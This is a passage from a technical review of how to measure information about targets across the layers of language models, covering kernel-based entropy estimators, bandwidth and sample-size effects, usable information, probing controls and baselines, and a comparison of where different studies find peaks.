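| Table | Similarity between classes | Nonzero eigenvalues | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | e⁻¹ = 0.368 | 0.684, 0.316 | 0.624 |
| States, perpendicular | e⁻¹ = 0.368 | 0.684, 0.316 | 0.624 |
| Joint, perpendicular | e⁻² = 0.135 | 0.568, 0.432 | 0.684 |
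| States, close | e⁻⁰·¹ = 0.905 | 0.952, 0.048 | 0.191 |
| Joint, close | e⁻¹·¹ = 0.333 | 0.666, 0.334 | 0.637 |

The estimate for the perpendicular layer is 0.624 + 0.624 − 0.684, or about 0.56 nats. For the close layer it is 0.191 + 0.624 − 0.637, or about 0.18 nats. Yet the exact mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, at both layers, because the state identifies the answer perfectly.

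A late layer could cause this drop by adding the same vector to every state, which removes no information about the answer. If the added vector is perpendicular to both of the perpendicular states and three times as long, the squared distance between the classes after rescaling to unit length is exactly 0.2, and the estimate falls from 0.56 to 0.18. If we subtracted the average state before rescaling, the classes would point in opposite directions at both layers, and both estimates would be 0.62.

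### Bandwidth, sample size and the target's embedding

Two unit vectors are at most 2 apart, when they point in opposite directions, so with a bandwidth of 1 every similarity is at least e⁻², or 0.135. If a layer's states all point in similar directions, the values in its similarity table are all near 1, and the layer scores low however much information the states carry about the target.

Bandwidth sets the resolution of the measurement. If we reduce it to 0.1 for the states and targets in the example, both layers score 0.69 nats and the fall disappears. At a bandwidth of 10, both score below 0.01. Real states differ from one another even within a class, so a very narrow bandwidth makes each state similar only to itself, and the estimate rises to its maximum at every layer. Skean and colleagues point out that shrinking the bandwidth trivially maximises the estimate, while a very large bandwidth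 hides any dependence.

The choice of bandwidth has changed a published conclusion. In *On the Information Plane of Autoencoders*, Tapia and Estévez (2020) re-examined networks trained to reproduce their input through a narrow middle layer. With an earlier rule for choosing the bandwidth, a network with 32 units in that layer appeared to lose information late in training, even though it needed that information to reproduce its input well. The apparent loss disappeared under Tapia and Estévez's rule, which adjusts for each layer's scale and number of dimensions. Scaling states to unit length, as Chang and colleagues do, also removes differences in overall scale between layers and keeps distances from growing with the number of dimensions, but it doesn't remove a direction that all the states share.

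The estimate depends on sample size even when the geometry stays the same. Suppose 100 prompts have 100 different next tokens, the states are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the token vectors. With a bandwidth of 1, the estimate is 2.73 nats. With 200 such prompts, it is 3.02 nats. A larger sample can shift the estimate as well as make it more precise, so only estimates from equal numbers of prompts are comparable.

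The choice of target vectors also limits the estimate, which can't exceed H(Y). In the four-prompt example, this ceiling is 0.62 nats. If the squared distance between the vectors for A and B were only 0.2, the ceiling would be 0.19 nats at every layer, however well the states separated the answers. In the ridge study, the ceiling depends on how similar the model's embeddings of the possible answers are. *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy* (Wickstrøm, Løkse et al., 2019) used a separate bandwidth of 0.1 for labels, which makes different labels almost completely dissimilar. In the example, this would raise the ceiling to 0.69 nats but leave the estimates for the two layers at 0.62 and 0.19 nats.

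### Checks and their costs

The most direct check is to recompute the whole curve over a wide range of bandwidths and see whether the peak stays at the same layer. Swapping the Gaussian kernel for another, as Chang and colleagues also did, doesn't replace this check. If the peak appears only at wide bandwidths, the later states have probably moved closer together without becoming indistinguishable. The main drawback is computing time, which rises with the cube of the number of prompts because the method requires computing eigenvalues. The computation is quick for 100 prompts, but takes about a thousand times as long for 1,000.

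Wickstrøm and colleagues instead chose a bandwidth for each layer, testing between 75 and 300 candidates at first and keeping the one whose similarity table best matched the labels. This gives the classes a fair chance to show up in every layer, but tuning the measurement with the labels can inflate the result. It also gives different points on the curve different resolutions.

Shuffling the targets shows how large an estimate can be when no real relationship exists. With 100 perpendicular states and 100 perpendicular tokens, the estimate stays at 2.73 nats after shuffling because every pairing produces the same table, so this value is no evidence that the states predict the tokens. Skean and colleagues build this comparison into DiME, which subtracts the average estimate over random shuffles from the estimate for the true pairs. The difference is small at very narrow and very wide bandwidths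 and peaks in between, so the bandwidth can be chosen to maximize it. They used five shuffles in most experiments, and each shuffle requires computing the eigenvalues of a new joint table.

Subtracting a shuffled baseline doesn't correct for geometry. With four prompts, one third of all shuffles keep the two classes intact, and the rest give an estimate of exactly zero. The baseline averages 0.19 nats for the perpendicular layer and 0.06 for the close one. After subtraction, the estimates are 0.38 and 0.12 nats, so the threefold difference remains.

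Using several estimators helps if they fail in different ways. Binned, noise-based and matrix-based estimates all respond to the spacing of the states, so if they peak at the same layer, the spacing may be the reason. A neural critic could learn to ignore a vector that the model adds to every state, which makes it a more independent check, but it needs separate training and tuning at each layer. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) calls existing sample-based estimators "brittle", so a disagreement between estimators may be hard to interpret. As a further test, Abdelaleem and colleagues suggest splitting the data into between one and ten equal parts and checking how the estimate changes as the parts shrink. If the change is roughly linear, they extrapolate to an infinite sample; otherwise, they recommend reporting that the estimation has failed. This test requires enough prompts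 for even the smallest parts to be usable.

Finally, a claim about the peak needs an interval for the peak layer itself. Published curves, including those of Chang and colleagues, usually show an interval around the value at each layer. These intervals don't directly show how often a different layer would have had the highest estimate. All layers process the same prompts, so their errors tend to rise and fall together, and two layers' intervals can overlap even if one layer has the higher estimate in every sample.

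A better procedure is to draw many subsets of prompts, compute the full curve for each, and record which layer has the highest value. The peak might fall between layers 9 and 11 in 95% of subsets, for example. No subset should contain repeated prompts, because a duplicate lowers the diversity that the estimator measures. This rules out the ordinary bootstrap. The subsets should also come from a much larger pool, or they will overlap and make the peak look more stable than it is. For subsets of 100, that means collecting and labelling thousands of prompts. Even then, the interval reflects only the variation in which prompts are drawn. In the four-prompt example, every balanced subset would put the peak at the perpendicular layer, although the exact information is the same at both layers.

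## How much can a limited decoder read at each layer?

The matrix-based estimate depends on the distances between states, which are only loosely related to how well a decoder can predict the target from them. Usable information measures decoding directly. It is the amount of information about the target that the best decoder in a chosen family, such as all linear classifiers, can extract from a layer's states. How it changes across layers depends on the family and often on the amount of training data.

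### A definition that names the observer

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a family V of decoders, each of which turns a state into a probability for every possible value of the target. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest average penalty that any member can achieve, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct value:

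H_V(Y | Z) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y | Z)]

(Strictly, this is an infimum, since the best decoder may only be approached as its weights grow.) H_V(Y) is the same quantity for decoders that receive no state and so give the same probabilities every time. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

The arrow is there because the quantity isn't symmetric. Y may be easy to compute from Z even when Z is very hard to recover from Y.

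Xu and colleagues require every decoder family V to include decoders that ignore the state, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

"A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints" uses encryption as its main example. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same information about the sender's plans, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decrypting the message creates usable information. The data processing inequality therefore doesn't apply to usable information, which can increase with depth.

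### A peak without any loss

Usable information can also fall while the exact information stays the same. Suppose the state at some layer has two coordinates, a and b, and the label is their XOR, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The label and both coordinates are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The state determines the label, so the exact mutual information is 1 bit.

A linear decoder adds up the coordinates with fixed weights and converts the sum into a probability. Neither coordinate carries any information about the label by itself, and the best linear decoder gives both labels a probability of one half for every input, so the usable information is 0 bits. A straight line can put three of the four combinations on the correct side, but a linear decoder that does this loses more on the fourth than it gains on the other three.

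Suppose the next layer computes the XOR and adds it to the state as a third coordinate, c. A linear decoder can put all its weight on c, so the usable information rises to 1 bit. If a third layer subtracts c, the usable information falls back to 0. A decoder with a small hidden layer could compute the XOR itself and would read 1 bit at all three layers. The linear decoder's peak comes from a change in how the layers store the label.

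When the target is the correct next token, the model's own performance limits how far the curve for linear decoders can fall at the final layer. The unembedding is a linear decoder, so if the decoders receive the final state after the model's usual normalisation, the best of them must predict at least as well as the model. Other targets, such as the grammatical class of the current word, have no such guarantee, because the model does not have to keep them in a linear form.

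### From a probe's errors to bits

In practice, a probe stands in for the best decoder. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explain how an ordinary probing experiment yields an estimate of usable information:

1. Record the hidden states of a frozen model at one layer, for a training set and a held-out set of prompts.
2. Train the probe on the training set to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct target. This is the search for the best member of the family.
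3. Measure the cross-entropy on the held-out set, which estimates H_V(Y | Z).
4. Subtract the result from the cross-entropy of the best constant prediction, which estimates H_V(Y).

For four-option questions with evenly spread answers, the best constant prediction gives each letter a probability of 0.25, at a cost of 2 bits per question. Suppose three probes each answer the same eight held-out questions, and all three get the same six right:

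| Probe | Probability of the correct letter on the six right answers | Probability of the correct letter on the two wrong answers | Cross-entropy (bits) | Estimated usable information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Confident | 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| Overconfident | 0.9 | 0.001 | 2.61 | −0.61 |

All three probes have an accuracy of 75%. Accuracy depends only on which letter a probe ranks first, so it would be the same for a layer read by the cautious probe and one read by the confident probe. By definition, the best decoder in the family can't have a negative value, because at worst it would ignore the state. The negative value in the last row therefore means that training failed to find that decoder, perhaps because the probe had too few examples.

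Usable information is much easier to estimate than exact mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that depends on the complexity of the decoder family and typically shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of examples. The bound is loose, though. If the decoders' log-probabilities stay within 5 nats of zero, one of its two terms is still 0.27 nats for 10,000 examples at 95% confidence.

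A probe's estimate, like those from MINE and InfoNCE, is a lower bound on exact mutual information, so a drop in the estimate across layers can't show that the exact value has fallen. It can still show that a linear decoder is able to read less, provided the probes are trained equally well at every layer.

### How powerful should the probe be?

A sufficiently powerful probe might learn the task itself, and so reveal little about what the model has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They took the standard task of labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech, and built a control version that gave each distinct word a random label, the same in every sentence. A probe can succeed at the control task only by memorising each word's label. They called the difference in accuracy between the two tasks selectivity.

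They ran the test on ELMo, an earlier language model built from recurrent networks. On its first layer, a linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real labels, and its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe.

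The choice of score also changed which layer ranked higher. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would let a probe look up the word's usual part of speech.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue against restricting the probe, because they think probing should estimate exact mutual information. A probe's cross-entropy is an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty, so the best-performing probe gives the closest estimate, however complex it is. But they also note that a model's representation of a sentence can't contain more information than the sentence itself. They conclude that probing may not be well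 grounded, and that the field needs a formal definition of how easily information can be extracted.

Following their advice would flatten an information curve, so it couldn't show where information peaks. As probes improve without limit, the estimate at each layer approaches the true value, which is the same for every layer. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore conclude that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing. They treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property.

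In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) later defined ease of extraction by limiting the data instead of the decoder. Their observer starts with prior beliefs, updates them on N labelled examples, and then predicts new targets with and without the state. The Bayesian mutual information after N examples is the amount by which the state lowers the observer's cross-entropy, and it can be negative. Suppose two unrelated variables each take four equally likely values, but an observer who has seen no data believes the second is twice as likely to match the first as to take any one of the other three values. Knowing the first variable then raises the observer's cross-entropy on the second by 0.07 bits.

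With unlimited data, this quantity converges to exact mutual information if the observer's possible beliefs include the truth, and to usable information otherwise. With limited data, its value depends on the number of examples. Pimentel and Cotterell found that when labelled data were very scarce, using the high-dimensional states of the transformer BERT led to worse predictions than using no state. A layer that scores best with a probe trained on 500 examples might therefore not score best with one trained on 50,000.

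Control task results can be hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the model to do the task instead of training a separate classifier on its states. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels, which would make it the least selective one tested, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The suggested explanation is that accuracy on random labels depends on the state as well as on what the probe has learned, because a state that makes the word easy to identify also makes any fixed assignment of labels to words easy to learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as evidence that a representation genuinely encodes a property, which is a stronger reading than this result supports.

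A control is most informative when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning recover the correct answer when inserted into another run. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of about 0.26 for the Qwen 2.5 model and 0.28 for the Llama 3.1 model, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

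### The model's output layer as the decoder

Researchers can avoid training a probe by applying the model's own output layer to the states of earlier layers. The decoder then can't learn the task from labelled examples. But this limits the decoder family to the output layer, which was trained to read only the last layer's states, so a low score at an earlier layer may mean only that the layer stores the information in a different form.

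Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* to detect questions that a given passage doesn't answer. Their target was the wording of the question, not its answer. At each layer, they passed the hidden states through the output layer and recorded the probability of each token in the question, with and without the passage in the prompt. The layer's score is the difference in cross-entropy, in bits per token, and they summed the scores across layers.

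On three datasets, using Llama 3 and Phi-3 models of 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, the summed score separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than the alternatives tested. It needed little more computation than running the model once. On another dataset, SQuAD, it classified 74.8% of cases correctly, compared with 51.8% for an earlier method that probes the last layer. The advantage was much smaller on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries (55.9% against 55.2%). The separation depended heavily on the instruction. With the prompt "Is this question answerable?", the average scores on 100 examples were 0.322 for answerable questions and 0.321 for unanswerable ones.

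Without an instruction, the summed scores were between −4 and −5 bits. Usable information as Xu and colleagues define it can't be negative, but these scores can, because a fixed output layer can't ignore the passage when the passage makes its predictions worse. The sum also counts whatever persists in the residual stream again at every layer, so it isn't an amount of information. It may still be a useful warning signal, but it doesn't locate information at a particular depth.

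Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, used the answer as the target. Their prompts stated a fact, such as a person's native language, and then asked for it in different words. They applied the final normalisation and the unembedding to the last-token state at each layer and measured the log-probability of the answer. In the Llama models, this log-probability was generally higher at intermediate layers than at the last one. In other models, it rose over many layers and then levelled off or fell.

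For these curves, Yuan and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly, with the model's own prediction as the target. The last layer therefore always ranked the target first. The curves fall after the peak because the last layer gave the target less probability than the peak layer did, and an accuracy curve would not have shown this fall.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to exploit the pattern by multiplying the state at one late layer by five. On a broader set of prompts of this kind, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 54.3% to 75.0% for Llama 2 7B and from 57.7% to 73.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Stopping at the best single layer gave much of the same gain (70.8% and 67.5%), which makes sense because enlarging a state reduces the relative weight of every later update. The results don't directly validate the usable-information curve, since the researchers picked the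 layer by its accuracy on 500 validation examples. The gain was much smaller on Natural Questions, where Llama 2 7B improved from 75.8% to 78.2% with a factor of three.

### What a layer adds to a baseline

A high score at some layer may reflect information that was already easy to read from the input. Researchers usually correct for this by training one probe on the layer and another on a baseline, such as the word's embedding, and subtracting the baseline's score from the layer's. But this penalises a layer for discarding information that the baseline contains. If a layer encoded part of speech only for words that are ambiguous out of context, it would score below the embedding, even though it held the information that the embedding lacks.

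Conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced, avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline B together with the layer's state Z, and the other receives B together with a vector of zeros. The difference in their cross-entropies estimates

I_V(Z → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, Z)

The state then only has to supply what the baseline is missing.

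Conditioning on the embedding, instead of using simple subtraction, changed the shape of some curves. With subtraction, ELMo's first layer had 0.20 bits of usable information about part of speech beyond the embedding, and its second layer had 0.16. With conditioning, they had 0.22 and 0.20, so the gap between the layers halved. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, information about part of speech appeared to decay in the later layers under subtraction. Conditioning showed that only the information already in the embedding decayed, while the information that came from context persisted into much deeper layers. The differences between layers also shrank for grammatical relations, but the curves for named entities and sentiment didn't change.

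The embedding is no use as a baseline for the last-token state, because all prompts that end in the same token share it. A more demanding baseline would use the whole prompt, for example its word counts.

### Floors and ceilings

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to read every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score that a decoder can reach from a stated set of simple inputs, without the model's states. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. Garg calls the gap between them headroom, and reports the fraction of it that a probe recovers:

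U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg computed floors for several well-known results on language models, including Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes, which predict the coordinates of places from Llama 2's hidden states. For places around the world, the floor was 61%, the share of the variance in location explained by counts of short letter sequences in the names. The probes explained 88% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 91% for the 70-billion-parameter one, so they captured at least 70% of the variance that the floor left unexplained. For places in New York City, the floor was 33%, and the probes explained 22% for the smaller model and 36% for the larger. Those scores can't show that the models have a map of the city, because names that contain boroughs or street numbers could account for them.

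The text-only baseline was even harder to beat for probes that read a user's age, gender, education or economic status from a conversation. A classifier given only the words was right 92% to 98% of the time, compared with 94% to 98% for the published probes. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with assigned attributes, so the attributes were often evident in the text. The published accuracies therefore can't show whether the model represents the user internally.

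A single information curve has the same floor and ceiling at every layer, so normalising it can't move the peak. Normalising can show whether the whole curve lies so close to the floor that the peak means little. It matters more for comparing curves from different datasets, including in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests.

Garg demonstrates this with small transformers that combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. To weight the studies correctly, a transformer has to infer how much their true effects differ. Garg probed the states for the total precision of the studies, which depends on this variation. The probe explained 64% of the variance on data like the training data, but only 40% on out-of-distribution data. In conditional probing, the gain from the state also fell, from 0.58 to 0.31.

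In this artificial task, however, Garg could calculate the ceiling exactly. It had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47 because the new data contained less information about the hidden variation. The decoder recovered 78% of the headroom in distribution and 82% out of distribution, so the states were about as informative as before, relative to what the input allowed.

Ceilings are much harder to find for language tasks, where predicting the answer from the text can require knowledge that the probe's training data don't contain. Garg set the ceiling to 1 for the published language-model probes, except for a board game whose rules fix the answer. Setting it to 1 in the artificial task would have made the share recovered appear to drop from 64% to 34%, and the effect of poorer data would have looked like a failure of the model's states.

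## Do other models, targets and measures show the same peak?

Many studies report a peak in the middle or upper layers of a language model, but few measure information about the correct next token, which Chang and colleagues found to peak at layer 10 of 12 in GPT-2 Small. Others measure how well each layer preserves the input, represents the meaning of a text, or separates correct answers from wrong ones, and some measure only how much the states vary. The peaks occur at different depths, sometimes within the same model. Even when the target is the next token, information about it doesn't always decrease in the last layers.

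### The current word and the next

Voita and colleagues gave their next-word and masked-word models the same architecture, training data and starting weights, so the difference between the two models' curves comes from the training objective. They also trained a third such model, for translation. For each model, they collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most common words and word fragments. Because every state is unique, they sorted the states at each layer into 10,000 clusters, then counted how often each cluster occurred with each word or fragment. The table of counts has 10 million cells, twice the number of occurrences, so the estimates of mutual information are probably somewhat too high.

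In the translation model, Voita and colleagues examined the encoder, the half that processes the source sentence. Like the next-word model, it lost information about the current word from layer to layer, but much more slowly. The encoder's states feed into the other half of the model rather than predicting a word themselves, and that half probably works better when they preserve exactly which word the source contained.

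Voita and colleagues found that information about the next word rose towards the top of their next-word model, whereas Chang and colleagues found that it fell in the late layers. Voita and colleagues counted clusters in a model trained from scratch on ordinary sentences, while Chang and colleagues compared similarities in a pretrained model that they had fine-tuned on artificial number sequences. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. The late fall that Yuan and colleagues saw in Llama models was also missing from some other models.

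Information about an answer can also have parts that change in opposite directions across layers. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, and distinguishes information from the text alone from information that requires both text and image. In most of the models, the text-only part grew until the second-to-last layer and then dropped sharply, while the combined part spiked at the last layer. The measurements used the output layer as the decoder, which gave no meaningful readings at intermediate layers for two of the models.

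### Do decoder-only models forget their input?

Wang, Ding and Zou (2025), in *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, trained linear decoders to reconstruct input tokens from a model's states. In OPT-2.7B, a decoder-only model, reconstruction improved sharply over the first layers, peaked at intermediate ones and declined towards the output. In RoBERTa-large, which was trained to fill in masked words, reconstruction declined gradually from the first layer to the last. Wang et al. describe the late decline in OPT as "forgetting", where the model discards details of the input as it shifts to predicting the next token.

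They use Fano's inequality to convert the share of recovered tokens, P, into a lower bound on the average information per token. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the bound is

P log₂(V − 1) − h(P)

where h(P) is again the entropy of a yes-or-no variable. The derivation assumes that all tokens are equally common, which is far from true of real text. If one word made up 5% of a text, a decoder that ignored the states and always guessed that word would seem to have extracted about 0.5 bits per token from them, given a vocabulary of 50,000. The recovery rates are therefore easier to interpret than the values in bits.

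The early rise in OPT probably occurred because the later states were easier for the decoder to use, not because they contained more information about the input. At the bottom of the model, each state consists largely of its own token's embedding, which already identifies the token.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found nearly the opposite shape with a similar target. They trained linear probes to identify the current token in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. The probes did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, partly recovered, and then got worse again near the end. Their probes mapped each state into the model's input embedding space and compared only directions, whereas Wang, Ding and Zou learned a separate set of weights for every token in the vocabulary. The studies also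 used different models, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

In a third study, *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) also found a low point in the middle layers. They used small nonlinear probes to detect from the last-token state whether particular words had appeared in a sentence. Accuracy fell after the first few layers and generally rose again later. They suggest that the model encodes concrete words again as it prepares its output.

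### Meaning and correctness

Text embeddings are vectors that represent whole texts for tasks such as classification, clustering and search. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested embeddings from every layer of several models on 32 tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average improvements of 2 to 16 percentage points. The best layer was often near the middle. This comparison favours intermediate layers, because the best of many will often beat a single fixed layer by chance, but chance is unlikely to produce an average gain of 16 points.

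Rizwan and colleagues used the same collection of tasks and agree that the final layer is often not the best. But in the newer models they tested, the best scores usually came from the last few layers. On classification, search and text similarity, performance improved at first, dropped at around 40% to 60% of depth, and then recovered. Skean and colleagues, by contrast, often found the best embeddings in the middle of the network. Reranking, in which a system reorders a list of search results, gave almost the same score at every depth.

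The way a study turns token states into one vector can also affect the curve. Rizwan and colleagues tested whether a sentence lay closer to a paraphrase than to a sentence with similar wording but a different meaning. Performance often dipped in the middle layers when they averaged the states of all tokens, but stayed level or improved slowly over those layers when they used the last-token state.

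For answer quality, the best depth of 56% to 70% in five models, mentioned earlier, comes from an experiment in *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026). The experiment's weak readout compared states after a correct answer with states after no answer. A better one compared correct answers with wrong ones. Armstrong and colleagues averaged this difference over 50 questions to get a direction in the space of states, then chose the candidate answer that lay furthest along it. In Gemma 2 2B, this picked the right answer to 66.5% of difficult science questions, compared with 44.4% when they ranked answers by the model's own probabilities.

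The location of this peak is less certain than its height. Armstrong and colleagues searched only seven depths between 60% and 90%, so they would have missed an earlier peak. For the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, the shallowest depth searched (layer 9 of 16) did best on the validation questions, yet accuracy was 44.7% there and 53.2% at layer 12. The meaning of "correct" also varied between tasks. The direction learned from science questions did 11 to 27 percentage points worse than the models' own probabilities at choosing plausible sentence endings.

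Some reported peaks are only slightly higher than the values at other layers. In *AdaptiveK* (2025), a linear probe predicted the complexity of a text from the states of Gemma 2 2B. The correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.766 at layer 4, 0.814 at layer 22 of 26, and 0.801 at layer 24. The difference between layers 22 and 24 is small enough that another sample of texts might reverse it. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, cites several studies that used brain recordings as the target and found the best match in intermediate or mid-to-late layers.

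### Entropy without a target

The matrix-based estimator first computes the entropy of the states, and many studies report only that entropy. They usually compare the tokens within one prompt rather than the last tokens of many prompts. They also don't rescale the vectors to unit length, so a few very long vectors can dominate the result.

In Pythia, a family of decoder-only models, Skean and colleagues found a deep dip in this entropy at the middle layers. They think left-to-right training causes the dip by making the model filter out irrelevant detail, and they connect the dip with the good embeddings from the same layers. Image models give some support to the role of training. One that predicted image patches in sequence had both an entropy dip and its best performance in the middle layers, while four with other training objectives improved up to the last layer. But the dip can't be necessary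 for better embeddings at intermediate layers, because BERT, which fills in masked words, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer, also had them without a comparable dip.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with *Layer by Layer*, found a more mechanical cause. In an early layer, the model lengthens the first token's vector, often by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. This happens at a fixed depth in each model. In Pythia 410M, it was always layer 5, whatever the prompt. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces these "massive activations" to a single layer.

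A single vector can strongly affect the entropy. If a hypothetical prompt has 100 token vectors that are perpendicular and equally long, the entropy is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If the first vector becomes 1,000 times as long and the others stay the same, the entropy falls to about 0.002 bits. The last token's vector hasn't changed, so it carries as much information about the next token as before.

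Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested this cause directly by removing the first layer's feed-forward update at the first token in Llama 3 8B. This kept that token's vector at an ordinary length, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

A layer can have high entropy without having much information about a target. When Skean and colleagues replaced words with random tokens, the entropy of the early layers rose, although random text offers little basis for predicting what comes next.

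In *Surfing the Activation Wave*, Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) used entropy to choose layers for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them. The small model can draft better if it receives some of the large model's states. Entropy peaked at layer 28 of Qwen3-4B, whose 36 layers they number from 0, and at layer 26 or 27 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, entropy was also high in the first layer, so they considered only layers past the middle when choosing a single one.

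A drafting model that received only layer 28 of Qwen3-4B did at least as well on average as one that received three layers chosen by a standard rule, so entropy can be a useful guide for choosing which layers to give a drafting model. But entropy is a poor measure of how much information a layer contains about the output. The entropy of Qwen's last layer was 0.044, compared with 0.469 at layer 28, even though the model computes its prediction from the last layer alone.

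### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which states vary locally, and it can be far smaller than the number of coordinates. Researchers can estimate it from distances between neighbours. When points are evenly spread in d dimensions, doubling the number inside a sphere requires multiplying its radius by 2^(1/d). So the states vary in about two dimensions if the 20th neighbour is typically 1.41 times as far away as the 10th, and in about ten if it is only 1.07 times as far away.

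Cheng and colleagues applied a method of this kind to the last-token states of 20-token passages in five models with 32 layers each. The states had 4,096 coordinates but an intrinsic dimension only in the tens. In four of the models, the main peak in intrinsic dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. The peak was much weaker for passages with shuffled words and absent in untrained models, so it seems to reflect something the models learned about language.

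Probes for grammar and plausibility reached their best accuracy during this high-dimensional phase and generally stayed about as accurate as the dimension fell. The states had stopped varying in some directions without becoming less useful for these tasks. For example, if a layer discarded the subject of each planet question but kept the letter of the correct answer, the dimension would fall and a probe for the letter would be just as accurate.

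Intrinsic dimension was high in some of the same middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B where Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found very low entropy. These findings are compatible because intrinsic dimension was measured across the last tokens of different passages, while entropy was measured across all the tokens within a prompt. An enormous vector at the first token can dominate the entropy measurement, but the intrinsic dimension measurement doesn't include that vector.

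### Peaks that aren't about depth

Some studies estimate mutual information inside a model without tracking how information about a target changes across layers. In *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a neural estimator to measure the mutual information between the last token's states at consecutive layers. They subtracted the average for single tokens processed alone and called the difference "information emergence". The values were similar at every layer, so they averaged them across layers and reported how the measure grew with token position in a text. In ordinary sentences, it levelled off at around the sixth token.

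The reported absolute values are too high to be correct. In one test, each input listed four of 25 countries in order, which allows 303,600 different inputs. Two layers can't share more information than the input's entropy, which is 18.2 bits here, and subtracting the single-token average should reduce the result further. But the values at the end of the list were 29.5 for GPT-2 XL and 85.6 for OpenLlama 3B. The estimator may have memorised its samples, a known weakness of such methods.

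*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) also reports "MI peaks", but these are steps in a model's written reasoning, not layers. Estimated information about the correct answer jumps at these steps, which make up at most 5% of all steps.

### Comparing the peaks

The table gives depth as a share of the model's layers, counted from the input.

| Study | Model | Target | Measure | Token position | Depth of the peak |
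|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | Transformer trained on next words | Next token | Mutual information from clusters | Each token | Top |
| Chang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned | Next token | Matrix-based estimate | Last token | 83% |
| Voita and colleagues | Transformer trained on next words | Current token | Mutual information from clusters | Each token | Bottom |
| Wang, Ding and Zou | OPT-2.7B | Input tokens | Linear decoder | Each token | Intermediate |
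| Rizwan and colleagues | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, two embedding models | Current token | Linear probe | Each token | Earliest layers |
| Skean and colleagues | Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba, BERT | Embedding tasks | Task score | One vector per text | Often near 50% |
| Rizwan and colleagues | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, two embedding models | Embedding tasks | Task score | One vector per text | Usually the last few layers |
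| Armstrong and colleagues | Five Llama, Qwen and Gemma models | Correctness of a given answer | Position along a direction | Last token of the answer | 56–70% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Five 32-layer models | None | Intrinsic dimension | Last token | About 20–60%; OPT 53–72% |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Six decoder-only models | None | Matrix-based entropy | All tokens in a prompt | Lowest in the middle |
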